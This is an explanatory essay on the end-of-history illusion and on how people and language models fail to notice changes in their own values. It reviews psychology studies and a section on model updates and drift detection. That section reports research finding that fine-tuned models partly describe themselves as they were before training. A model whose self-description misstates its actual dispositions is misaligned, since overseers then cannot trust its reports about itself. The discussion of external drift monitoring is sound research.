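# The end-of-history illusion and the failure to notice changes in one's own values

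## What it takes to notice that one's values have changed

The end-of-history illusion, which psychologists named in 2013, is people's tendency to recognize that they have changed in the past but underestimate how much they will change in the future. People also tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, and in some experiments they defend choices they never made. These failures of self-knowledge all bear on whether people can tell that their values have changed. Researchers have recently begun asking similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can also change and which learned to talk about themselves from human writing.

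### Values and how psychologists measure them

A value is what a person or system treats as important across many situations, such as security, honesty or achievement. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) points out that values are broader than attitudes, which concern a single object such as a tax or a politician. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. Schwartz adds that people rank their values by importance, and that the tradeoffs between them guide action. Going to church may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and novelty, so the decision depends on how a person weighs all of these.

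Questions about narrow topics can make values seem to change when only circumstances have. Schwartz's example is a four-item battery that sorts respondents into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they choose for their country. One of the goals is fighting rising prices. When researchers replaced it with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially, because people are more likely to choose the first goal when inflation is high and the second when unemployment is high. A rise in prices could therefore move a respondent from one group to the other.

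Schwartz derives ten broad values from the needs of the body, the demands of getting along with others and what groups need to survive, and he arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together. Acting on a value tends to obstruct those on the opposite side, as with stimulation and security. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 items on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first pick their most and least important values, which anchor their ratings of the rest. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used a much shorter form with one item for each value. A single item carries more measurement error but is easy to follow.

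All such ratings are self-reports, meaning what a person or model says about its own values, traits or behavior, and they are only as good as the speaker's access to them. Schwartz (2021) acknowledges in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the survey assumes people have consciously articulated values and can report them accurately. In his later questionnaires, respondents read short portraits of other people ("It is important to her to have a good time") and judge how similar each person is to them, which requires only that they recognize their values when they see them described.

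People might claim values they don't act on. Schwartz addresses this concern in his survey proposal by citing links between value ratings and behavior, including voting, choice of university subject and religious observance. Some of the links are weak. Among 3,210 South Africans, alcohol use had a correlation of −0.18 with tradition and 0.12 with hedonism. The ratings provide some information about conduct but leave much of it unexplained.

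Value drift is gradual change, intended or not, in the values that guide a person's or a system's behavior. Using German panel studies that ran for 18 and 26 years, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that adults' values still change, though more slowly than young people's. Many scholars have assumed instead that values largely settle by early adulthood.

### One person at two dates

Take an invented person, Marta, who rates the ten values at the age of 34 and again at 44.

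| Value | What it covers | At 34 | At 44 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Achievement | Success through demonstrated competence | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | 3 | 6 | +3 |
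| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4 | 5 | +1 |

Directional change is the difference between two measurements, positive for a rise and negative for a fall. Marta's rises and falls cancel out, so her average directional change is zero. Absolute change ignores the sign, and by that measure she has moved 14 points in total, or an average of 1.4 per value. An analyst who averaged the signed differences would conclude that her values had not changed, although she used to be ambitious and adventurous and now puts security and the people close to her first.

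Her average rating is 3.9 on both dates, so she has not simply become more generous with high marks. If she had, every rating would have gone up while her priorities stayed the same. To avoid mistaking such a rise for a change in values, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, subtracted each person's average from their scores before looking for change.

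Not every difference between two sets of ratings reflects a change in values. In earlier research that Smallenbroek and Stanciu review, the correlation between two rounds of value ratings averaged about 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Few people acquire new values in six weeks, so much of the gap between 0.75 and a perfect correlation is presumably noise in how people answer. Marta's one-point rise on tradition could easily be noise too. Her three-point drop on stimulation and three-point rise on security, an opposing value on the circle, are harder to dismiss.

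### Predicting, recalling and detecting

Marta might be able to predict this change beforehand, recall afterwards what she used to value, and notice when someone attributes to her a view she doesn't hold. Any one of these abilities can fail while the other two work, though people often conflate them as self-knowledge.

Suppose a researcher asks her at 34 to predict how she will fill in the form at 44. She raises security by one point and leaves the other ratings unchanged, so she has forecast one point of absolute change, but she will undergo fourteen. At 44 she still remembers her old ratings, and she would object at once if the researcher presented the old sheet as her current one. Remembering them may not improve her next forecast, though. She can acknowledge all fourteen points of change and still expect to be much the same at 54, which is the end-of-history illusion in its basic form.

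In another version of the story, Marta foresees at 34 how children and a mortgage will change her, and her forecast is right on all ten values. By 44 she has forgotten both the forecast and the original form. When the researcher asks how she answered ten years ago, she says she rated security 5 and stimulation 3, though she had actually rated security 3 and stimulation 5. She explains that she was never reckless. This is recall bias toward the present, which means remembering an earlier opinion as closer to one's current opinion than it was. She is as clear as ever about what she values today, and she would spot a false account of it.

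Suppose Marta's forecast was correct and she remembers both forms accurately, so that only detection fails. A few minutes after she completes the second form, the researcher gives her a doctored copy on which her rating for security is 2 instead of 6, and asks why security matters so little to her. Marta replies that things have generally worked out. People have done much the same in experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that a choice presented as one's own is not the one made. Marta would have recalled the 6 if the researcher had asked her directly what rating she gave. Without that question, she would have had to compare the two ratings unprompted while explaining the 2.

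In that last story, Marta's values stayed the same and only the record changed, so missing a swapped answer is weaker evidence about value drift than it may appear. It does show that a person can have the necessary information and fail to use it.

### When memory supplies the record

Marta cannot tell that her values have changed by examining only her present ones, however carefully. Rating security a 6 feels the same at 44 whether she rated it a 3 or a 6 ten years earlier. She needs the earlier rating and some assurance that both ratings are on the same scale. The old form, kept in a drawer, would supply the earlier rating. Most people have no such form and have to rely on memory, which may construct the past rating from the present one.

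Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe an account of how this works, the implicit theory of change. To recall an earlier state, a person assesses the current state, brings in a belief about how much she has changed since, and infers the earlier state from the two. Write *p* for the present rating and *d* for the change she believes has occurred. The past she arrives at is *p* − *d*. If she then compares present and past to see how much she has changed, she gets

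*p* − (*p* − *d*) = *d*.

The true earlier rating doesn't affect the result, so Marta only gets back the belief she started with, though it now feels like a finding. If she thinks she was always cautious, *d* is 0, and she recalls a 6 for security and finds no change, although her rating has changed by three points. She can also overestimate the change. If she believes that parenthood transformed her, *d* might be 5, and she will recall a carelessness she never had. Vanier and colleagues mention the parallel case of people who expect their skills to have improved and, when they haven't, remember having been worse than they were.

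Recollection is probably part memory and part inference. If Marta's answer falls midway between her true old rating and the one she would infer by assuming she hadn't changed, she will recall a 4.5 and notice half of the change. Only a record from the time can show how far off she is.

Even that record has a weakness, because self-ratings have no outside standard and the respondent's own standard can change. Vanier and colleagues describe a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3 because "the worst pain imaginable" now means something different. They also describe a 1979 study in which people who took part in training to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, though in interviews they called the training beneficial. The researchers suspected that the participants' idea of dogmatism had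 changed. Their remedy was the "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again after the training, so that both ratings are based on the same understanding of dogmatism.

A then-test replaces the old record with a recollection, so people's implicit theory of change affects the answer again. People may have filled in the old form using a different standard, but what they recall now may be distorted to fit the present. This problem is worse for values than for back pain, because values are themselves standards by which people judge things. Someone whose values have changed can use only the new ones to judge whether the change was large or welcome.

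### Language models, and how they change after release

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece in response to text it receives. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), algorithms adjust the weights during training when the model makes mistakes, so the model picks up patterns from very large collections of data. Programmers do not write its rules by hand. Much of a language model's training data is human writing, including what people have written about themselves.

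Developers then train the model to be useful, usually in the two steps described in *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). In supervised fine-tuning, they make the model more likely to produce the responses in a set of good examples. In preference optimization, they use pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and train the model toward the preferred kind. *Value Drifts* uses the term "value drifts" for shifts in the values a model expresses during this training. It defines a model's value on a topic, such as immigration, as the probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. Schwartz would call that an attitude. Such shifts count as value drift in the broader sense only if they are consistent across many situations.

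Language models continue to change after release when businesses fine-tune them, which means training them further to specialize them for work such as legal research or medical triage. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and Kaplan (2026) warns in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that new weights can alter behavior anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the reason for the update.

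Providers also change the model behind a familiar name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behavior toward users without corresponding public disclosure. The paper traces one DeepSeek model name through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on those releases, so they were not silent by this definition, but a customer who went by the name alone would have had no reason to suspect a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for changes from outside by querying 189 access points at ten providers every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities attached to a single piece of output. It flagged 37 likely changes. The method responds to many kinds of technical change, so the count doesn't show how many affected values.

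A system's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall's examples include revised standing instructions and changes to the documents a system retrieves. Notes that an assistant saves from earlier conversations and rereads later would work similarly. They enter its context, the text a language model can read while it produces an answer, and as they accumulate they may change what it treats as important. Deleting the notes would undo the effect. Fine-tuning is harder to undo because the new weights overwrite the old ones, and the model keeps no copy of its earlier version to consult.

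This is why Kaplan rules out asking the model. The weights that may have changed also generate its descriptions of what it is like now and what it used to be like. A saved copy of the earlier model, or its stored answers to a fixed set of questions, can serve the same purpose as Marta's drawer, but someone else has to keep that record. Kaplan also compares two samples from one unchanged model to learn how much they differ by chance, just as a psychologist would want to know how much Marta's ratings vary over six weeks.

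Models answer questions about themselves fluently, but their answers might not show that their values had changed. They might instead repeat the human error and describe a self that has hardly changed. A model could have learned this habit from the people whose writing it was trained on. It could also understate its own change for a reason with no human parallel, such as training that altered its behavior without updating its self-description. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models they had fine-tuned partly described themselves as they were before fine-tuning. A transcript alone would not reveal which of these causes was responsible.

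## The 2013 studies that named the end-of-history illusion

The most direct way to test whether Marta can foresee her own values would be to record her forecast at 34 and give her the form again at 44. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) avoided the ten-year wait by questioning people of different ages at the same time. Some predicted how they would change over the next ten years, while others, ten years older, reported how they had changed over the last ten. When 34-year-olds expect less change over that decade than 44-year-olds remember, one group appears to be mistaken. The psychologists argued that the error lay mainly in the younger group's predictions.

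### Forecasts at one age, memories at another

More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part. Nearly all came through the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a French television show that invited viewers to join social science studies. They received no money but were promised feedback on their well-being. In the three main studies, about 80% or more were women, though the gap between forecasts and memories also appeared among men. Visitors to such a site may think about personal change more than most people do.

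In the first study, 7,519 adults took a ten-item test of five broad personality traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, emotional stability, openness to experience and extraversion. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be "reporters", who retook the test as they would have answered ten years earlier, or "predictors", who retook it as they thought they would answer ten years later. For each person, the researchers averaged the absolute changes across the five traits. They compared predictors with reporters ten years older, from 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds up to 58-year-olds with 68-year-olds.

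Pairing the ages in this way accounts for people's tendency to change more when they are young. A 20-year-old who remembers being 10 is right to expect less change by 30, so comparing her forecast with her own memories would make a correct expectation look like an illusion. The studies avoid this problem by using what 30-year-olds remember of their twenties, although this assumes that the two generations' twenties are much alike.

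Predictors expected less change than reporters remembered. The researchers measured this gap with regression, a statistical method that here separates the effect of predicting from the effect of age. The coefficient for personality was −0.14. Because they coded predictors as 1 and reporters as −1, the gap was roughly twice that size, or 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). They made the same comparison for values and everyday preferences.

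| What people rated | Participants | Measure of change | Coefficient | Approximate gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | Average absolute change on five traits | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Values | 2,717 | Average absolute change on ten values | −0.46 | 0.92 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | Number of five favorites marked "different" | −0.19 | 0.38 |

The gap was widest for values. Participants rated ten values from Schwartz's inventory, so their task was close to Marta's. The gap for values narrowed with age but was still present among people aged 50 and up, with a coefficient of −0.34. The gap for personality was about the same size at every age.

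This design is vulnerable to memory errors, since reporters who exaggerate how different they used to be will widen the gap. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore asked about facts that people should remember well: their favorite kinds of music, vacation and food, their favorite hobby, and the name of their best friend. Reporters said whether each was the same as ten years earlier, and predictors said whether it would be the same ten years later. The researchers thought faulty memory was unlikely to explain a gap in answers about best friends, because people of all ages would have to be keeping the same best friend but misremembering a change. The gap appeared again, though it was small among the oldest participants, with a coefficient of −0.08.

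The last study, which was much smaller, tested whether the illusion affects how much people will pay. The participants were 170 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some named their current favorite band and the most they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favorite band of ten years ago and the most they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, and the second $80. The researchers concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes.

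The prices were hypothetical, however. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, also points out that the two groups knew different things. Someone pricing an old favorite band may have disliked its later albums or already seen it many times, while someone pricing a current favorite can hope that its best work is still to come. That could produce a difference in price even if everyone judged the stability of their own tastes correctly.

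### Whether the remembered change was real

None of these comparisons measured anyone's actual change. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues used data from a separate survey, Midlife in the United States, in which 3,808 adults had taken a personality test in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. The survey used a different test and scale, so they could not compare the sizes of the changes directly. Instead, they compared intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two sets of ratings agree. Identical ratings give a correlation of 1, and more change gives a lower figure.

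The Americans' scores on their two tests had a correlation of 0.52. In the French sample, the correlation was 0.51 between present and recalled personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. By these figures, people remembered about as much change as people actually undergo, but predicted too little.

The match between 0.52 and 0.51 is weaker evidence than it looks that people report past change accurately. The two samples came from different countries and filled in different questionnaires. The Americans also took their tests roughly a decade apart, so chance variation in their answers will have lowered the agreement between tests, just as it does for value ratings taken six weeks apart. The French participants rated their present and past selves in a single session, with their first answers fresh in mind. If some of the difference between the Americans' two tests was noise,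 they changed less than 0.52 suggests, and the French participants may have overstated their own change. Even a perfect match in the amount of change would not show that individuals correctly remembered what they had been like.

The researchers made no such check for values, an omission Jarrett also criticizes, so the largest effect in the paper is the least protected against faulty memory. If participants reporting past change inferred their old values from an implicit theory of change, the study compared beliefs about past change with beliefs about future change. If they instead remembered their old values as closer to their present ones, they understated their change, and the true gap was wider than the researchers found.

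### How a good forecast can look like no change

Within days of the paper's publication, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected on his blog to the way it turned forecasts into amounts of change, calling this "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". The psychologist Thom Baguley agreed in *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) and explained the problem with an example.

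Suppose a man scores 50 for extraversion on a scale from 0 to 100. He expects his score to move about 15 points over the next ten years but can't tell which way, so he may end up at 35 or 65. If a researcher asks him to forecast his score as a single number, his best answer by the usual measure of error is the average of the two, 50. The researcher then subtracts his present score from his forecast and wrongly concludes that he expects no change.

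In symbols, let *x* be his present score, *X* his unknown future score, and E the average over the futures he thinks possible. The method of the 2013 studies gives

|E[*X*] − *x*| = |50 − 50| = 0,

while the amount of change he expects is

E|*X* − *x*| = (15 + 15)/2 = 15.

The first quantity can never exceed the second, and it falls short whenever a person thinks the change could go either way.

People reporting past change know which direction they moved in, but people predicting future change don't. Suppose 100 people all score 50, and over the next ten years half rise by 15 points and half fall by 15. At the start, each sensibly predicts a score of 50, which counts as no change. Ten years later, each correctly reports a change of 15. The method would show a large illusion even though nobody had made a mistake. Knowing the likelier direction helps only partly. Someone with a three in four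 chance of rising by 10 points and a one in four chance of falling by 10 should predict 55, which counts as 5 points of change even though she expects to change by 10.

Forecasts of values have the same problem. A woman may expect her career to matter either much more or much less to her in ten years, depending on whether she has children. She could reasonably predict the same rating for achievement that she gives it now.

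The objection also weakens the check against the American survey. A best guess about someone's future personality is likely to be closer to their present personality than their actual later personality is. Forecasts could therefore agree with present personality more (0.65) than real retests do (0.52) even if people forecast well.

All this assumes that people answer with an average of their possible futures. They might instead picture one specific future, in which case the man with a score of 50 would write down 35 or 65, and his predicted change would be the correct 15. People do expect some changes in a particular direction. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, gave the same ten-item test to 140 college students. On a seven-point scale, those looking ahead expected on average to be 1.06 points more dependable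 and 0.88 points calmer in ten years. Those looking back recalled becoming, on average, only 0.24 points more dependable and 0.10 points calmer.

For these items, the average directional change was larger in the forecasts than in the memories. On all ten items, however, recalled changes varied more from person to person than predicted changes did. The students may have forecast the usual course of growing up and left out individual departures from it, which they could not foresee. Leaving these out makes forecasts look too stable when researchers average absolute changes, but it is not necessarily a mistake.

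Ellenberg thought the objection also applied to the questions about music and friends, even though "same" and "different" have no direction. David Berreby explains his reasoning in a January 2013 postscript for Big Think. A person can expect to change a lot overall and still answer "same" to every specific question without contradicting herself. Suppose each of her five favorites has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. "Same" is the best answer each time, so she predicts no changes in total. On average, though, two of the five will change, and people looking back on a decade will report those changes.

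A detail in the paper's supplement fits this explanation. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which left room for doubt, but Quoidbach and colleagues reduced the answers to two categories for clarity. On the original scale the coefficient was −0.06, still statistically significant but much smaller than the −0.19 reported in the main text. Most of the preference effect therefore appears only after the researchers discard the uncertainty that the objection is about.

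### Asking directly how much people will change

Asking people how much they will change, but not in which direction, avoids the problem, because the man who expects to move 15 points either way can answer that he will change quite a lot. Quoidbach and colleagues had asked such a question in a follow-up, because they recognized that people might foresee change without knowing what form it would take. They had 1,163 adults from the same website rate how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, how much they would change over the next ten, or both. Predictors again expected less change than reporters ten years older remembered (coefficient −0.74, p = 0.007). The paper does not describe the rating scale, so the coefficient gives the direction of the gap but little idea of its size.

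Berreby regards this as the only study in the paper that compares like with like. Baguley is more doubtful about the effect as a whole. He reports that commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed the raw data where possible, and that the illusion largely disappeared. He concludes that the effect, if it exists, is probably much smaller and more fragile than it first seemed, though blog comments are weak evidence.

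The direct question in the 2013 follow-up was about the whole person, but Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked specifically about values. In their study, 82 undergraduates in Britain and 135 Chinese undergraduates in Macau rated change in their values from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). British students who looked back ten years gave an average rating of 5.10, and those who looked ahead gave 3.83. The Chinese students' averages were 4.68 looking back and 4.67 looking ahead.

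The British students were about 22, so those looking back were comparing themselves with who they were at 12. They had good reason to expect less change in the next ten years. Guo and Spina also asked other students about change over a single year, where growing up is a weaker explanation for the gap. The 47 British students in this group still reported more personal change in the past year (4.87) than they expected in the next (3.83). The Chinese students again showed no gap.

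In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) had 934 people rate the importance of their values in the past, present and future. They kept the sign of each change, and averages of signed forecasts do not shrink in the way Ellenberg describes. For example, if half of a group will rise by 15 points and half will fall by 15, the average forecast and the average outcome are both zero. The differences between past and present were still generally larger than those between present and future. However, each person rated all three periods, so some of this gap may reflect a real slowing of change with age.

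Ellenberg's objection therefore does not explain the whole gap. When researchers ask directly, many people predict that they will change less than they say they already have, or less than people ten years older say they have. To learn whether these forecasts are wrong, researchers have to measure the same people again later.

### Why people might expect so little change

Quoidbach and colleagues proposed two causes. First, most people think well of their character, principles and tastes, so they may be reluctant to consider losing them. They also like to feel that they know themselves, and the prospect of change threatens that feeling. Second, imagining a future self is harder than reconstructing a past one, and people may take that difficulty as a sign that change is unlikely. The researchers acknowledged that their data could not show what causes the illusion. Jarrett thought the first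 explanation ignored many people's self-doubt and pessimism.

If self-regard is responsible, people should expect others to change more than they will. Renoult, Kopp and colleagues, in *You'll change more than I will*, tested this with 134 University of Ottawa students, who were 19 on average. The students rated how much they liked things that people associate with youth, such as Top 40 music, or with old age, such as playing bridge. They also estimated how much they would like them at 70, then did both for a typical person of their own age and sex. On a seven-point scale, they expected their own liking for the youthful items to fall from 4.88 to 3.34, and the other person's from 5.56 to 3.31.

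This fits the self-regard explanation, but it fits the other one too, since people may find it easier to apply a stereotype of old age to a stranger than to themselves. The students also expected their peers to have more youthful tastes at 70 than today's 70-year-olds have. Renoult and colleagues take this to suggest that people underestimate change in others as well, though less than in themselves. But the students could have been right, because people may keep the musical tastes of their youth as they age.

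In *Predicting our own and others' future preferences*, people expected the least change in themselves, more in someone close to them and the most in a generic peer. People usually think well of their friends and can also picture them vividly as they are now, so either could explain why they expect friends to change less than a generic peer.

Some of the effect may come from people's beliefs about personality in general rather than about themselves. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change in the population between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality traits as changing less than nearly all the other characteristics. Yet in long-running surveys of 166,971 people, those traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. Someone who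 thinks that personality barely changes in anyone will predict little change in herself, whether or not she is pleased with who she is. That belief would not explain why people remember having changed so much.

### Japanese and American participants

Brian Haas of the University of Georgia and Kazufumi Omura of Yamagata University compared cultures for clues to what causes the illusion. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes their two studies. They measured the illusion by subtracting the future change a person predicted from the past change that person reported. This measure is looser than the 2013 definition because someone who has settled down by middle age and correctly predicts little further change will still get a positive score.

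The first study used existing data on about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans, who had rated their life satisfaction, family relationships, work, health and finances for the present, ten years earlier and ten years ahead. People in both countries reported more past than future change in life satisfaction, family relationships and work, but the difference was larger among the Americans. The Americans also tended to rate their past as worse than their present, whereas the Japanese tended to rate it as better.

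In *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*, Haas and Omura report that the second study sampled 794 Japanese and 815 Americans. Participants rated their personality for the same three points in time, and the gap was again larger among the Americans. Americans with higher self-esteem reported more past change. People who felt they knew themselves well predicted less future change, and that feeling was more common among the Americans.

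These links favor the idea that people want to think well of themselves and feel sure of who they are, but they are only correlations. Guo and Spina, however, found that self-enhancement, the tendency to rate oneself above a typical member of one's group, did not account for the difference between their British and Chinese students. How distant students felt from their past selves accounted for part of it. The British students felt more distant than the Chinese students did, and the more distant students felt, the more change they reported. Guo and Spina suggest that Westerners may overestimate how much they have changed, in which case at least part of the error lies in their memories rather than their forecasts.

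## Studies that followed the same people over time

Researchers can find out whether forecasts or memories are wrong by testing people, recording their forecasts, and giving them the same test again later. In January 2013, Jarrett called for data on actual change, and psychologists have since collected it for personality, values and life satisfaction. Forecasts tend to fall short of the change measured later, but the measurements may explain much of the shortfall.

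### Forecasts, outcomes and memories

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed two groups of students. The first was 155 college students from across the United States, who took part in December 2013 and again a year later. The second was 203 seniors about to graduate, who took part in May 2016 and again four months later. The researchers thought graduation might change people noticeably even in four months.

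On the first date, participants rated their current personality and the ten Schwartz values, then rated both as they expected them to be on the second date. On the second date, they rated themselves again and then tried to recall their earlier answers. These ratings gave a predicted, an actual and a remembered change for each person. The graduating seniors also took a ten-question quiz on both dates, with items such as how many of the world's tallest buildings are in the United States, and estimated their own scores.

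The table gives the differences between these changes as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The figures are weighted averages over all the measures in both groups. A minus sign means that the change named first was smaller or less positive.

| Comparison | Absolute change | Directional change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted against actual | −0.72 | +0.22 |
| Recalled against actual | −0.51 | −0.03 (not significant) |
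| Predicted against recalled | −0.18 | +0.30 |

As in the 2013 study, people predicted less absolute change than they remembered, but the difference was small. Both amounts were far below the change the researchers measured. If the measurements are right, people also underestimate how much they have already changed, and the 2013 comparison of predictions with memories understated the illusion.

Ellenberg's objection still applies to the −0.72, because when people expect to change but can't predict in which direction, their single best guess may not show the change they expect. It doesn't apply to the −0.51, because the students had already changed by the second date. The results also varied widely between measures, and one personality test did not show the pattern.

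### Forecasts that leave out decline

Molouki and colleagues wanted to find out whether people expect to get better or worse. To define "better", they asked 100 other people how they would feel about a rise or a fall in each trait and value. On average, these people welcomed rises and disliked falls in all five traits and in nine of the ten values. They were neutral about the tenth value, conformity, so the researchers left it out. For the remaining traits and values, the researchers counted a rise as an improvement and a fall as a decline.

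On the five-item personality test, about half of the first group had improved after a year and half had declined. The 78 who declined fell by an average of 12.25 points on a 100-point scale, but they had predicted a rise of 3.62. The 77 who improved rose by 13.07 points, having predicted 7.73. Forecasts were therefore off by 15.87 points among those who declined and by 5.34 among those who improved. In both groups, those who declined also made larger errors than those who improved on every other measure, including values.

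People can therefore expect too little change and too much improvement at the same time. A student who predicts a rise of 3.62 and then falls by 12.25 has predicted less than a third as much change as occurred, and in the wrong direction. She still expected to keep improving rather than stay the same.

The 155 students forecast an average rise of about 5.7 points, but the actual average rise was about 0.3. If every student had predicted exactly 5.7, those who declined would have missed by about 18 points and those who improved by about 7, the same difference between the groups as in the actual forecasts. So the difference doesn't show that people heading for a decline are especially bad at foreseeing it. The whole group's optimism still needs explaining, and Ellenberg's objection can't explain it, because the best guess about a change that averages close to zero is close to zero.

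The meaning of "decline" is less clear for values. With conformity left out, Marta's changes add up to −1 instead of zero, so she would count as slightly worse merely because she now cares more about security and less about adventure. Molouki and colleagues partly addressed this in the second group by asking participants which changes they considered improvements, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

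Foad and colleagues found a similar optimism that is easier to interpret. Among the 124 British undergraduates in one of their studies, those who rated concern for others (such as equality and forgiveness) and self-interest (such as power and wealth) expected both to become more important. These are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, and in studies of real change one usually falls as the other rises. The students seem to have overlooked that when some values become more important, others tend to become less so.

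### The dispute over life satisfaction

Life satisfaction is a judgment of how well one's life is going, not a value, but researchers have compared forecasts of it with outcomes in much larger samples than the two groups of students. They disagree about the evidence from Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), the survey Quoidbach and colleagues used in 2013 to check their personality results. In *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) analyzed responses from 2,390 adults who answered three rounds of the survey, about nine years apart. In each round, people rated their lives at present, ten years earlier and ten years ahead, from 0 (worst life possible) to 10 (best life possible). Harris and Busseri compared the forecasts from the second round with the ratings people gave in the third.

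Average life satisfaction barely changed, from 7.98 in the second round to 7.94 in the third, although people had forecast 8.20. Adults under 60 tended to expect too much improvement and older adults too much decline. Harris and Busseri also found that 35.9% of people had forecast too little absolute change, 37.7% the right amount and 26.4% too much. They concluded that most people do not have the end-of-history illusion about life satisfaction.

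In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They objected that a stable average can hide a lot of individual change, just as the average height of all the elevators in a skyscraper hardly varies although each one is constantly moving.

Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much 3,909 participants expected their life ratings to change with how much they did change, ignoring direction. On average, the ratings changed by 0.15 points more than people had predicted, and this underestimate appeared from the early forties to the early seventies. Ignoring direction matters because rises and falls cancel out in an average. Suppose three people all rate their lives 5 and expect to reach 6, but ten years later one is at 9 and the other two are at 3. The average rating has not changed, so the group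 overestimated its improvement. Yet the individual ratings moved by 4, 2 and 2 points, and each person had forecast a change of only 1.

Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, repeated the comparison with their own 2,390 participants and got nearly the same result. The average absolute change was 0.97 points, against a predicted 0.82. When they took the direction of change into account, the result reversed, and people had expected 0.26 points too much improvement. They replied that the direction of change matters very much.

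The averages of 0.97 and 0.82 are also consistent with the finding that only 36% of people expected too little change. Because people answered in whole numbers, Busseri and Harris counted a forecast as wrong if it missed by at least one point. By that measure, 36% expected too little change and 26% expected too much. If both groups missed by about 1.6 points on average, that difference in their sizes is enough to produce the 0.15 gap between the averages. The gap reflects a modest imbalance among the people who were wrong and doesn't describe most people.

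The 37.7% counted as "accurate" predicted how much their rating would change, but not always in which direction. Someone who predicted a one-point rise and then fell by one point would be counted as accurate. Only 31.6% of the sample correctly predicted their later rating, so about 6% predicted the right amount of change in the wrong direction.

Expecting more change would not necessarily have made people's forecasts more accurate. In the data that Harris and Busseri published, people's third-round ratings correlated 0.36 with their own forecasts but 0.52 with their second-round ratings. The averages and spreads imply that the forecasts typically missed by about 1.8 points (as a root mean square), while predicting no change for everyone would have missed by about 1.5. People did underestimate the total amount of change, but the changes they predicted made their forecasts worse.

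*Forecasting life satisfaction across adulthood* (2013) followed more than 10,000 adults in Germany, aged 18 to 96, over six successive five-year intervals. There too, younger adults overestimated how satisfied they would be five years later, and older adults generally underestimated it.

### How random error imitates change

Both sides in the MIDUS dispute treat the difference between a person's two ratings as change in that person, but some of the difference is chance. A person may answer 7 one day and 8 on another because they are in a better mood, and this adds one point to their absolute change whichever day comes first.

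Suppose that each rating is the person's true position plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*. If the person hasn't changed, subtracting one rating from the other removes the true position and leaves the difference between the two errors. That difference has a standard deviation of √2*σ*. If the errors follow a bell curve, its average size is

√(2/π) × √2*σ* = 2*σ*/√π ≈ 1.13*σ*.

With an error of 1 point, someone who has not changed appears, on average, to have moved 1.13 points. Someone who has moved 1 point appears to have moved 1.40, and someone who has moved 3 points appears to have moved 3.02. Error therefore inflates apparent change most when real change is small, as it is likely to be over a few months.

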